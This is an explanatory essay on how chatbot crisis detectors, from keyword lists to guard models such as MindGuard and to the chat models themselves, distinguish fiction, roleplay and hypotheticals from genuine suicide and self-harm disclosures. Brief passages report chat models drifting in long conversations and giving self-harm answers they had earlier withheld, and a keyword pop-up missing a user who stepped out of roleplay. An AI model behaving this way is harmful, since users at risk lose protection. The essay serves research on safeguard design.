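# Telling fiction, roleplay and hypotheticals apart from genuine crisis disclosures

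## What has to be told apart, and why the same words can mean different things

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude receive many messages about suicide, self-harm and drugs. Some come from people in danger, and others from novelists, players of text games, students, and people who want to see how the chatbot will react. The companies that run these chatbots try to direct users in danger to help, often with a helpline number, but prefer not to treat everyone else as if they needed it too.

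The same message can come from someone writing fiction or someone in crisis. Suppose two women each type, "I'm writing a novel. Write the letter Anna leaves for her sister on her last night." One is a novelist, and the other is suicidal and means to leave the letter for her own sister. A program that receives only those two sentences has no basis for answering the two women differently.

### What counts as a crisis disclosure

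A crisis disclosure is a message in which a person reveals, directly or indirectly, that they themselves are at risk of suicide, self-harm or overdose. These risks overlap but are distinct, so a system that screens for only one will miss the others.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, and clinicians grade it by severity. The Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *C-SSRS—Screening* (2009), a form of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, has five grades. At grade one, a person wishes to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up. At grade two, she has thought of killing herself, but not of how. At grade three, she has considered a method but has no plan and no intent to act. At grade four, she also has some intent to act. At grade five, she has worked out at least part of a plan and has some intent to carry it out. *Love and Suicide*, a study that used the scale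 with patients, counts grade one as passive ideation and the other four as active.

An interviewer determines the grade by asking questions. She asks about method, intent and plan only if the person says yes to thoughts of killing herself, and she also asks how often the thoughts come, how long they last and whether the person can stop them. A chat message usually comes without these answers. If someone types that she wishes she could sleep and not wake up, a reader can tell that she meets the first grade, but not whether she meets any of the other four.

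The form also has a separate part for behaviour, which lists writing a suicide note and giving valuables away as preparatory acts. Anna's letter is a page of manuscript for the novelist, but for the other woman it comes close to a preparatory act, even though a machine drafts it.

Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately damaging one's own body tissue without intending to die. The International Society for the Study of Self-Injury's definition, quoted in *Advancing a temporal framework for understanding the biology of nonsuicidal self-injury*, also excludes culturally accepted practices, presumably including tattooing. The same article cites a meta-analysis in which 17.2% of adolescents and 5.5% of adults outside clinics had injured themselves at least once, and it describes self-injury as a significant predictor of later suicide. So a user who writes that she hurts herself to calm down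 and has no wish to die may be telling the truth and still be at risk. *Non-suicidal self-injury in adolescents* points out that the definition in the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, leaves out self-poisoning, although people often poison themselves without suicidal intent.

Overdose is harder to classify because intent is often unclear even afterwards. In *Suicide by Opioid*, Pergolizzi, Breve and colleagues (2021) distinguish people who take opioids with the definite aim of dying from people whose intent is passive, and they write that nobody knows how many American opioid deaths were suicides. Asking survivors has not settled the question. *Suicidality as a Predictor of Overdose among Patients with Substance Use Disorders* cites one study in which 58.0% of patients who had overdosed reported a desire to die, and another in which only 6.6% of survivors firmly expressed an intent to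 die. Part of that gap must come from the wording, since a desire to die is less definite than a firm intent. A chatbot is likely to encounter the less definite kind of statement, and a drug user who says he no longer cares whether he wakes up is at risk of overdose whether or not a clinician would call him suicidal.

People also disclose indirectly. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI therapist named Ash, used a language model to label transcripts for risk. The model was instructed to separate genuine suicidal ideation, including ideation expressed tentatively or indirectly, from general distress. Its instructions also said that denial can coexist with genuine risk.

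### Four framings and six messages

A framing is the stated or implied purpose of a message. Four framings recur in messages about suicide and drugs: fiction, roleplay, research or hypothetical questions, and tests of the system. The first five of the six invented messages below are examples of these framings, and the sixth has no framing.

1. "I'm writing a novel. Write the letter Anna leaves for her sister on her last night."
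2. "Stay in character as the ship's doctor. I'm the captain, and I'm telling you I don't want to see another morning."
3. "For a class paper: why do some people who survive an overdose say they had stopped caring whether they woke up?"
4. "I want to kill myself. Only testing, I want to see what you say."
5. "Help me with a short story about a girl who wishes she could fall asleep and not wake up. She has my name for now."
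6. "I gave the dog to my neighbour today and finished my letters to everyone. I feel calm for the first time in months."

Messages 1 and 5 are framed as fiction, since the user wants a text about an invented person. Message 2 is roleplay, in which the user speaks as the character, in the first person and present tense, and the chatbot plays the other part. Most of what the user types as the captain would look the same if he were speaking for himself. Message 3 is a research question about drugs and concerns people in general. A hypothetical question is similar but is phrased with an "if". The user in message 4 is testing the chatbot, as a journalist, a worried parent or a bored teenager might.

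Message 6 has no framing and doesn't mention death. The two actions it describes resemble the preparatory acts on the Columbia form, but they also fit someone about to emigrate.

In tests of its Claude 4.5 AI models, Anthropic sorted single-message prompts into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous ones, with fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress as examples of the ambiguous kind. Grouping these together is sensible for a test because the user's intent is unclear in all of them, but it is unclear for different reasons. The writer of message 3 states a purpose that may not be the real one. In message 6 the writer gives no purpose, and it is unclear what they mean by telling anyone about the dog and the letters.

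### Whether the framing is sincere, and whether the person is at risk

Whether the framing is sincere and whether the person is at risk are separate questions, though people who discuss these messages often treat them as one. A framing that the user knows to be false is a pretext. All four combinations of answers are possible.

| | The user is not at risk | The user is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The framing is sincere** | A novelist drafts her last chapter | A woman writes a real short story and gives the heroine her own wish to die |
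| **The framing is a pretext** | A user with no novel is curious what the chatbot will write | A person in danger claims to have a novel and wants the letter for herself |

The woman with the short story is writing fiction and is also in danger, so a choice between "fiction" and "crisis" doesn't cover her case. Producing the manuscript, with a date for the creative writing class, would prove that her framing was sincere but not that she was safe. Message 5 could come from her or from a student who has not yet thought of a name.

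The opposite mistake is to infer from the curious user's lie about the novel that he is at risk. People give false reasons for all sorts of requests, often out of embarrassment.

The table does not cover one kind of test. Without its second sentence, message 4 would be a plain but false disclosure with no announced framing. If a tester sends "I want to kill myself" without saying it is a test, a detector has no evidence that the statement is false, and it would be strange to design one that discounted it anyway.

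A system can also act without deciding whether the framing is sincere. Anthropic describes a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and flags both possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Either one brings up a banner that points to human support. The novelist and the woman in danger would presumably both see it. That is tolerable for a banner, but would be much less so if the flag alerted someone's family.

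What a user asks for is a separate question from whether they are sincere or at risk. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how eight language models respond to disclosures of suicidal thoughts, argues that a request for self-harm instructions may warrant a firm refusal, but that the refusal need not extend to the distress around it. A chatbot can withhold dangerous information from every user, but that doesn't settle whether a particular user needs help.

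### Searle on pretending to assert

A novelist whose heroine says "I want to die" has not told anyone that she herself wants to die, even though the words keep their ordinary meanings. To explain this, Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a report in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. According to Searle, the reporter makes an assertion, which commits her to the truth of what she writes and to believing it. She must also be able to offer evidence or reasons for it, and it must not already be obviously true to both her and her readers. Murdoch, who writes that a lieutenant pottered in a Dublin garden in 1916, takes on none of these commitments, so she has made no mistake if no such man ever lived.

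Searle's answer is that Murdoch pretends to assert, and he separates two senses of "pretend". In one, the pretender intends to deceive, as when a man pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service. A pretext is pretence of this kind. Fiction is more like pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades, where the player doesn't intend to deceive anyone. One message can contain both kinds of pretence.

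This distinction applies clearly to message 1. When the user says "I'm writing a novel", she is making an ordinary assertion about herself. All of Searle's rules apply to it, and if there is no novel, she is lying. "Write the letter" is a real request. Only the letter written in reply is fiction, and any despair in it is Anna's. The same applies to the first person in a roleplay. On Searle's account, Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson making assertions, and an actor pretends to be the character whose lines he speaks. In message 2, "I" appears to refer to the captain.

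This blocks the inference from a sentence in a story to a fact about its author, but it leaves open inferences from what a person does. Searle observes that people pretend to do one thing by really doing another. Somebody who pretends to hit a friend really does swing his arm, and an author pretends to assert by really writing sentences. Likewise, the user who asks for Anna's letter has really asked for it, perhaps at three in the morning and for the fourth time that week, and that can be evidence about her even though she has asserted nothing. Similarly, buying a cot is evidence that someone is expecting a baby, but not proof, because grandparents buy cots too. How strongly the request for the letter suggests that the user is at risk depends on how much more often people at risk make such requests than people who are not.

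Fiction can also include real things and sincere claims. Baker Street is a real street, and Searle takes the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, as a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. He adds that a story can convey a serious message that none of its sentences states, and that there is no general theory of how this works. This makes message 5 hard to interpret, because a girl who cannot say "I wish I wouldn't wake up" to anyone might be able to convey it through a heroine with her name.

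Searle concludes that no textual property marks a text as fiction, since what makes it fiction is the author's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reports wide agreement that no such property exists. The best candidate was free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator slips into a character's thoughts, but journalists use it too. The rest of Searle's theory, which defines fiction as pretended assertion, is less widely accepted, because people can also pretend to assert something when they mimic somebody or are being ironic, without writing fiction. Kendall Walton's rival account focuses on readers. It holds that a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, as a tree stump does for children who treat it as a bear. But that function also depends on things beyond the text, including the author's intentions, so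 on either account a crisis detector cannot establish from the text alone that a message is fiction.

All of this concerns what makes a text fiction. Fiction may still usually look different from confession, and a detector might use those differences to classify texts fairly well, though not with certainty.

### Counting the errors

A crisis detector is any component that decides whether a conversation shows a user at risk. It may be a list of words, a separate classifier or the chat model itself. Its two possible errors are a false alarm, when a user who is not at risk gets a crisis response, and a missed disclosure, when a user who is at risk does not get one.

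Suppose a detector reads ten messages, three of which are real disclosures from people at risk. It flags two of the three and misses the other. It also raises two false alarms, flagging a scene from a crime novel and a question from a nursing student. Recall is the share of real disclosures that the detector flags, here two of three, or 67%. Precision is the share of flags that are real disclosures, here two of four, or 50%.

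It is easy to raise either number by letting the other fall. A detector that flags all ten messages has a recall of 100% and a precision of 30%. One that flags only the plainest disclosure has a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%. Three in ten is also a far higher proportion of real disclosures than any general chatbot receives, and precision drops as that proportion falls.

Both kinds of error depend on whether the person is at risk, whatever the framing. The woman with the short story is at risk, so showing her a helpline number is not a false alarm, even if she replies, truthfully and with some irritation, that it is only a story. It would be a false alarm for the novelist, who is not at risk. *Beyond Simulations* warns in its labelling instructions that a flag is jarring and distressing for someone who is not suicidal.

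The arithmetic depends on someone who knows the truth, and researchers seldom have such a person, so they use expert labels instead. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), four experts with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience gave each of 206 user messages from public datasets one of seven labels: "no crisis" or one of six kinds of crisis, among them suicidal ideation, self-harm and substance abuse or withdrawal. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be mild, such as one expert choosing self-harm where another chose suicidal ideation. But none of the seven labels records how a message is framed. An expert would have to label message 5 as either suicidal ideation or no crisis, and a detector's recall and precision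 would then depend on that choice, even though nobody involved knew the girl's actual state.

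## How crisis detectors read a message

A crisis detector takes text and returns a decision. The simplest kind compares one message with a list of phrases. The most complex is the chat model itself, which reads the whole conversation and whose decision shows only in its answer. The more complex detectors can in principle account for a framing such as "I'm writing a novel", but most of their makers have never specified how it should affect the decision.

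### Word lists

A word-list detector checks whether a message contains any phrase that its makers associate with suicide or self-harm, and returns yes or no. It doesn't distinguish between speakers, so it flags a listed phrase whether it comes from a fictional character or from the user.

In October 2024, Character.AI, a platform where users create AI characters and chat with them, introduced a pop-up with the number of a suicide prevention line. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, keywords related to suicide or self-harm triggered the pop-up. The company announced it with other new features in response to a lawsuit alleging that the platform played a role in the death of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager in Florida.

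The news site Futurism tested the pop-up about a week later. In *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, Harrison Dupré reports that it appeared three times in a first round of 16 conversations, and only for two specific sentences. About a dozen other plain statements of suicidal thoughts or intent did not trigger it. Character.AI did not answer her questions, but after she sent them, the pop-up began to appear for more sentences, though still not for close variants of them. One would expect a list of phrases to fail this way, since each entry catches only one wording and someone has to think of each one.

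The test also covered roleplay. One character, whose profile offered help to people with suicidal thoughts, opened the chat with a scene in which the user was about to attempt suicide. The pop-up appeared once in that chat but did not reappear when the tester insisted that she was talking about real harm. A human reader would have understood that she had stepped out of the story, but her words presumably contained no phrase on the list.

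Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that Character.AI had introduced a separate model for teenagers and a pop-up triggered by language that refers to suicide or self-harm. A year later the company decided to stop under-18s from chatting with its characters by 25 November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported a two-hour daily limit until then. The ban reduces the number of young people at risk on the platform, but it doesn't improve a detector's ability to interpret adults' messages.

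A longer list of phrases misses fewer disclosures but also flags more messages that aren't disclosures. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017) built such a list in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*. They asked paid annotators whether the writers of 1,800 posts from suicide forums and Tumblr were suicidal. They then ranked the 500 phrases that best separated the "yes" posts from the "no" posts, and two suicide researchers cut these to 62. Over twelve months the list matched 1,884,248 tweets that appeared to come from England. The team's classifier labelled only 5.7% of them as possible suicidal intent and 48% as flippant, such as wanting to die because a shop had run out of the writer's favourite crisps. If those labels are roughly right, an alarm triggered by every match would have had a precision of about 6%.

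The team gives three of its phrases as examples: "asleep and never wake", "don't want to exist" and "kill myself". Of the six messages in the previous section, only message 4, from the user who says he is testing the chatbot, contains one of them.

### Classifiers that learn from labelled examples

A trained classifier uses weights instead of a list. Its makers collect texts, ask people to label them, and turn each text into numbers, such as how often it uses "I" or how many angry words it contains. A learning algorithm then looks for the weights that best reproduce the human labels. The classifier combines these weights with a new text's numbers to score each label, then either picks the label with the highest score or checks whether a score exceeds a threshold. Newer classifiers are language models that learn during training which features of a text matter, but someone still has to supply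 the labels.

The labels determine which distinctions a classifier can learn. With only "suicidal" and "not suicidal" to choose from, it has to lump a news report together with a recipe. Burnap and colleagues used seven labels, and their annotators applied them to a sample of tweets in these proportions:

| Label | Share of tweets |
|---|---|
| Possible suicidal intent | 13% |
| Flippant reference to suicide | 30% |
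| Report of a suicide | 15% |
| Information or support | 6% |
| Campaigning | 5% |
| Memorial or condolence | 5% |
| None of these | 26% |

Flippant remarks and news reports use the same words as disclosures, but they have their own labels, so they aren't classified merely as non-disclosures. Fiction has no label, so a line from a short story would have to be labelled "none of these" or, if it was convincing enough, possible suicidal intent.

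The best classifier found 58 of the 78 tweets that the annotators had marked as possible suicidal intent, a recall of 74%, and 64% of its flags were correct. It labelled 15 of the 20 tweets it missed as flippant. Burnap and colleagues attributed this to people using the same language seriously and in jest.

These results overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the team discarded every tweet on which fewer than three in four annotators agreed. That left 816 of the first 1,000. When the team drew another 2,000 tweets from the twelve-month collection, it discarded 879 (44%) because too few annotators agreed on a label. Among the rest, the classifier found 111 of the 170 tweets with possible suicidal intent, or 65%. It did better on the simpler question of whether the writer was suicidal: annotators confirmed 240 of the 282 tweets it flagged. This result also excludes the tweets on which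 annotators disagreed, and a message whose framing is in doubt is likely to be among those.

### Depicting self-harm and intending it

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for harmful content, which accepts text and images but not audio. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, developers can run it on both user messages and chatbot replies. It returns an overall flag and a score for each of 13 categories, three of which concern self-harm. The "self-harm" category covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, "self-harm/intent" covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and "self-harm/instructions" covers advice on how to do it.

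Separate categories for depictions of suicide and statements of intent come closer to what a crisis detector needs than a single "suicide" label would. A scene in which Anna's sister finds her belongs in the first category, while "I want to kill myself" belongs in the second. A developer looking for users at risk can monitor the intent score and ignore the score for depictions.

However, the separation depends on who is speaking, which fiction obscures. Only the instruction to stay in character distinguishes the captain's sentence in message 2 from one the user might say about himself. Whether that instruction lowers the intent score depends on the classifier's training examples. None of the 13 categories records that a text is fiction.

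OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports accuracy for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A perfect classifier scores 1. OpenAI's classifier scores 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, compared with 0.950 for sexual content. Sexual content is probably easier to detect because the words alone are usually enough to identify it.

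According to the guide, the classifier can flag a chatbot's reply even when the chatbot has declined to help. The developer decides what to do after a flag, and OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or taking action on the account.

### MindGuard

According to *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), most general-purpose classifiers look for sensitive topics, so they may treat a person who recalls harming herself years ago like one who intends to do it tonight. The paper's alternative is a guard model, developed mainly at the health company Sword Health for use with AI therapists. A guard model is a separate, usually small language model that labels messages by risk while the chat model answers them.

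MindGuard labels one user message at a time, but it also receives the conversation up to that point. If *m*₁ is the first message and *m*ₜ the latest, it computes

*y*ₜ = *f*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₜ), where *y*ₜ is "safe", "self-harm" or "harm to others".

The program puts the conversation and written definitions of the labels into a prompt, which MindGuard completes with a verdict and a category. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "unsafe". If a user mentioned her novel ten messages ago, MindGuard receives that message too, whereas a word list or a tweet classifier would not.

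The "safe" label covers depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma with no sign of present risk, and figures of speech such as drowning in work. In the training data, it also includes passive suicidal ideation if the person has strong reasons to stay alive. That person would still meet the first grade of the Columbia scale, so "safe" means that the therapist can carry on as before, not that the user is at no risk. The self-harm label covers direct and indirect suicidal ideation, extreme hopelessness about the future, and past attempts that bear on the present. It also covers questions about methods, with no exception for novelists or students.

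Crises are rare in real conversations, so the team trained MindGuard on invented ones. They worked with clinical experts to write about 300 scenarios, each with a patient's background, way of talking and level of risk. One language model played the patient and another played the therapist. In one scenario, the patient talks about loneliness for five messages, makes two borderline remarks and then, in the eighth message, discloses a wish to die. A third language model labelled every patient message using the whole conversation, including what came later. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 62.1% of them safe.

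For the test set, ten clinical psychologists played patients in typed conversations with an AI therapist. They played seven types of patient, including a retired lawyer, an electrician and a single mother, at both low and high risk. Three other psychologists labelled each message after seeing the conversation before it, but not the therapist's reply. They agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the 1,134 messages, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Fleiss' kappa does, was only 0.57. Alpha was much lower because 96.3% of the messages were safe, and most of those were easy to label. Disagreement must have been more common among the few messages that weren't safe.

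Only 42 of the messages (3.7%) were unsafe, and only 20 of those concerned self-harm. The table gives results for the two sizes of MindGuard and three general guard models. The second column shows how many safe messages each model flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. The last two columns show how each model handled self-harm without any threshold adjustment.

| Guard model (billions of parameters) | Safe messages flagged at 90% recall | Self-harm messages found | Safe messages labelled self-harm |
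|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard (8) | 3.1% | 15 of 20 | 13 |
| MindGuard (4) | 4.1% | 14 of 20 | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 6.6% | 7 of 20 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120) | 8.4% | 15 of 20 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 82.2% | 14 of 20 | 10 |

At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard catches about 38 unsafe messages and raises about 34 false alarms, so a little over half of its flags are right. To catch the same number, Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, raises about 72 false alarms, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard raises about 92. Training on clinical scenarios made a clear difference, since the off-the-shelf guard model the team built the larger MindGuard from flagged at least 15.0% of safe messages at the same recall.

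The advantage is much less clear for self-harm alone. In their unadjusted verdicts, the larger MindGuard and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard each found 15 of the 20 self-harm messages, with 13 and 12 false alarms respectively. With only 20 messages, a difference of one or two would mean little. MindGuard did better on threats to other people, finding all 22 messages while gpt-oss-safeguard found 15. The 90% figures combine the two kinds of risk, so they may overstate what MindGuard adds for a user who is a danger only to herself. But MindGuard is also 15 times smaller than gpt-oss-safeguard, which makes it cheaper and faster to run on every message.

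The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has to flag 82.2% of the safe messages when its threshold is lowered enough to reach 90% recall, even though its verdicts look respectable. Its scores are evidently poor at ranking the messages it has judged safe, so a lower threshold gains little.

Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether a flag helps. Simulated users began with ordinary worries and later disclosed a crisis. With no guard model, a therapist running on the language model GLM-4.6 carried on as if the user had disclosed nothing in 25.1% of conversations. When the smaller MindGuard could trigger an instruction to respond to the risk, the figure fell to 7.6%. The researchers call this an illustration rather than a full measure of safety. GLM-4.6 also graded the conversations. It had played the patients and labelled the messages in MindGuard's training data, so it may well share some of MindGuard's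 mistakes.

In the scenarios, patient descriptions and prompts printed in *MindGuard*, patients always speak to the therapist as themselves, and no user is writing fiction or playing a character. In Searle's terms, however, every conversation in the test set is pretence, because the psychologist who typed "I" meant the retired lawyer or the single mother. The labels record what a message would show if a real patient had sent it, which is sensible for an AI therapist whose users mostly do speak for themselves. But MindGuard therefore learned to treat "I" as the person sending the message, and the printed material includes no examples where it means someone else. On a roleplay platform it might well flag the captain in message 2, but these results don't show how often it would make such mistakes.

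### Past crises and other people's

MindGuard counts an earlier attempt only if it bears on the present. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) instead labels each crisis as either "ongoing" or "past". The benchmark, a set of examples for comparing detectors, has 600 test posts from the discussion site Reddit, which mental health professionals labelled for suicidal ideation, self-harm and several kinds of abuse. A post by someone who cut herself at school and has stopped gets "self-harm, past". If she still does it, the post gets only "self-harm, ongoing", because the current risk takes precedence.

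Distinguishing past crises from ongoing ones is useful because they call for different responses. An emergency number is the wrong reply to a calm account of a bad year at university, even if everything the user describes was real. The distinction is also difficult for detectors. Byun and colleagues gave the posts and the labelling rules to three leading chat models of 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models identified 93% to 97% of the cases of ongoing self-harm, but only 70% to 77% of the past cases. The test set has only 15 labels for past suicidal ideation, too few to draw firm conclusions.

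GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each matched the experts' labels exactly on 82% of posts. Some of their errors came from passing mentions. In a long post about how a change of medication had left her anxious about taking pills, one writer said she had once been afraid of harming herself. The experts labelled the post "no crisis", but both models labelled it past self-harm. GPT-5 also labelled a hope of dying in one's sleep as active ideation, while the experts labelled it passive. Gemini returned no label for 14 of the posts because its maker's content filter blocked them.

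Under another of the benchmark's rules, annotators label only what the poster has experienced and ignore general statements and stories about other people. If they are unsure, they leave the label off. The novelist's Anna therefore does not count, which seems right. The heroine of message 5, who wishes she could fall asleep and not wake up and who has the writer's name "for now", apparently does not count either. The post would be labelled "no crisis", and a detector that flagged the girl who wrote it would lose a point. The rule keeps guesswork out of the benchmark's labels, but a service that adopted it would knowingly miss disclosures that people make by writing about somebody else. The benchmark is no guide to how often people do this, because its posts come mainly from forums where people write about their own lives.

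### Flagging the story as well

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude.ai, where its classifier flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal ideation. The classifier is used to find moments when further resources could help, which requires detecting the subject but not whether the framing is sincere. It does not have to determine whether message 1 or message 5 came from someone at risk.

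This works because the flag brings up a banner that, according to Anthropic, offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or local services, drawn from a network covering more than 170 countries. The novelist can ignore it and keep writing, though a writer who spends a month on such a book may get a great many false alarms. Anthropic has evidently decided that false alarms do less harm than missing the girl in message 5. Its account gives results for Claude's own answers in these conversations but none for the classifier, so outsiders cannot check how often the banner appears or for whom.

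The design also discards information. A flag that means only "this conversation is about suicide" would be a poor basis for any more intrusive response, and a company that wanted one would still need to tell fiction, roleplay and hypotheticals apart from genuine disclosures.

### The chat model as its own detector

A chat model can respond to a crisis without a separate flag. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. ChatGPT is also trained to refer users who express suicidal intent to a local helpline. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reported that OpenAI updated its default model in October 2025, with advice from mental health experts, to recognise distress better. Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions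 for sensitive conversations and rewards appropriate answers during training. It defines "appropriate" partly from people's preferences and partly from its own view of how Claude should behave.

Of all the detectors, the chat model is best placed to handle a framing, because it has to understand that message 1 asks for a letter by Anna in order to write one. Unlike a classifier, it can also ask the user a question. Anthropic's tests of longer conversations check whether Claude asks for clarification and offers resources without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, responded appropriately in 86% of these conversations, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The company's 4.5 models responded appropriately to around 99% of single messages that signalled clear risk. Anthropic gives no such figure for the ambiguous group, which includes fiction and research, perhaps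 because it is hard to say how a model should answer an ambiguous message.

The chat model's weakness is that it also takes part in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable as a chat goes on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer it should have withheld. Anthropic examined a related problem using real conversations that users had shared, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. It had newer models continue these conversations partway through, as though the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic says a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said, which makes changing course harder.

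A long roleplay seems likely to make this worse. After forty messages as the ship's doctor, the chat model is working from a conversation in which it has treated the captain's despair as part of the plot forty times and the user has asked it to stay in character. A guard model reads the same conversation but hasn't played the doctor. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to block replies that break its rules, but it found that when such replies got through, a classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was.

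### What lies outside the text

All these detectors lack information that a friend of the user would have, such as whether there really is a novel, whether the user lost her job last week, and whether she has been giving things away. An interviewer with the Columbia form can at least ask about these things. A text classifier doesn't receive the time of day unless its makers supply it, and if a user asks for a farewell letter for the fourth time in a week, a detector that processes one conversation at a time has no record of the earlier requests. Farinhas and colleagues name this as a limit of MindGuard, since clinicians look for changes over several sessions, which can appear even when no single remark is alarming. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

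Companies could fill some of these gaps by keeping more data about their users, but users would have less privacy. Better training on the same texts would not fill the gaps. Burnap's annotators had only the tweet, the psychologists who labelled MindGuard's test set had only the conversation, and the experts behind CRADLE Bench relied on what each post explicitly said. A detector that scored perfectly on all three would always agree with a careful reader who knew nothing about the user beyond the text.

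## What the wording can reveal about the writer

A reader who has only the text may still learn something about its writer. To test this, researchers need texts by people whose mental state they know from another source. Suicide notes come closest to meeting this need. A coroner can establish that the writer died by suicide, and researchers can ask healthy people to write imitations for comparison.

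### Genuine and simulated suicide notes

Much of this research uses one collection, which the psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow published in *Clues to Suicide* (1957). *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack*, a study of suicidal statements on social media, describes it as the most frequently quoted corpus of suicidal texts. According to Jones and Bennell's *The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules* (2007), Shneidman and Farberow obtained 33 suicide notes written between 1945 and 1953 from the Los Angeles County coroner's office. They then asked 33 other people of similar age and occupation to write the note they might leave if they were planning suicide.

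Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues (2010), in *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, asked 11 mental health professionals and 31 psychiatric trainees to decide which of these 66 notes were genuine. They also trained several machine-learning algorithms to do the same. The algorithms started with 1,063 features of the notes: individual words, parts of speech, two readability scores, and emotional themes such as guilt, which three professionals had marked by hand. After discarding rare and overlapping features, the team kept the 66 that best separated the genuine notes from the rest.

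The trainees did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. According to the paper's abstract, the professionals were right 63% of the time and the best algorithm 78%, but the results table gives 60.9% and 74.4%. Pestian and Matykiewicz's *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes*, an earlier study of 66 notes, reported 71% for professionals and 78% for the algorithm, which was not a significant difference. So the wording gives some information about whether a note is genuine, but it is less certain that an algorithm classifies notes better than a clinician.

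The next table compares some of the features. The first two columns of figures show the averages per note that Pestian and colleagues report. Genuine notes were much longer, so the last two columns show those averages divided by the average note length.

| Feature | Genuine, per note | Simulated, per note | Genuine, per 100 words | Simulated, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 108.8 | 66.2 | – | – |
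| Numbers | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Past-tense verbs | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Present-tense verbs, except with "he", "she" or "it" | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Personal pronouns | 16.0 | 8.9 | 14.7 | 13.4 |

Length accounts for most of the difference in pronouns but not for the differences in numbers and past-tense verbs. Even those differences are uncertain, because the genuine notes varied so much that a few long ones may have raised the averages. In the team's best model, fitted to the whole collection, the frequency of proper names had the largest weight.

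In Jones and Bennell's analysis of the same collection, genuine notes had shorter sentences and about twice as many affectionate words, such as "love" and "dear". Genuine notes were also longer, so they had only about 30% more affectionate words for their length. Jones and Bennell used only these two features to classify each note, with a rule fitted to all the other notes, and classified 68.2% correctly.

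Genuine notes are also less explicit. Spiegel and Neuringer (1963) had three judges rate the 33 pairs without telling them that some notes were simulated. The genuine notes stated the intention to die less openly, used fewer words for suicide and gave the reader more instructions. In *Genuine and simulated suicide notes* (2014), Ioannou and Debowska summarise research that found that people who aren't suicidal tend to fall back on stock explanations ("I've had enough") and on anger or hatred. They add that other researchers have found such shared ideas about suicide in genuine notes too. In *Motivation and language behavior* (1959), Osgood and Walker similarly concluded that people who aren't suicidal can adopt a suicidal person's state in some respects but not in others.

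Healthy people asked to imagine a suicide note apparently write more about despair, and less about practical matters such as who should have the car, than people writing real ones. If so, bleak wording is poor evidence that the despair is the writer's own.

### Why a novelist is harder to recognise

Shneidman chose the imitators for their good mental health. If he suspected that someone had a personality disorder or a tendency towards morbid thoughts, he asked them to write about the happiest day of their life instead and discarded the result. This was a humane precaution, but it removed the people who are hardest to classify. The woman in the earlier example, who really is writing fiction but gives the heroine her own wish to die, would have been excluded.

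The imitators also had no particular reason to write well. Jones and Bennell point out that someone who forges a note to disguise a murder may be highly agitated and so write more like a suicidal person than these calm volunteers did. A novelist has a different reason to get it right, and may spend a week on Anna's letter and read genuine ones first. If she notices that they are affectionate and practical, she will make hers the same.

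A chatbot usually doesn't receive the letter. In message 1, the user writes 16 words and asks the chatbot to write the rest, so the letter's sentence length and number of endearments reflect how the chatbot writes. The user's 16 words are too few for most of these measurements.

Half the notes in the collection are genuine, which also makes the results look better than they would if genuine notes were rarer. At the threshold Jones and Bennell recommend, their rule accepts 73% of the genuine notes and 27% of the simulated ones as genuine. If only one note in a hundred were genuine, a note it accepted would have less than a 3% chance of being genuine.

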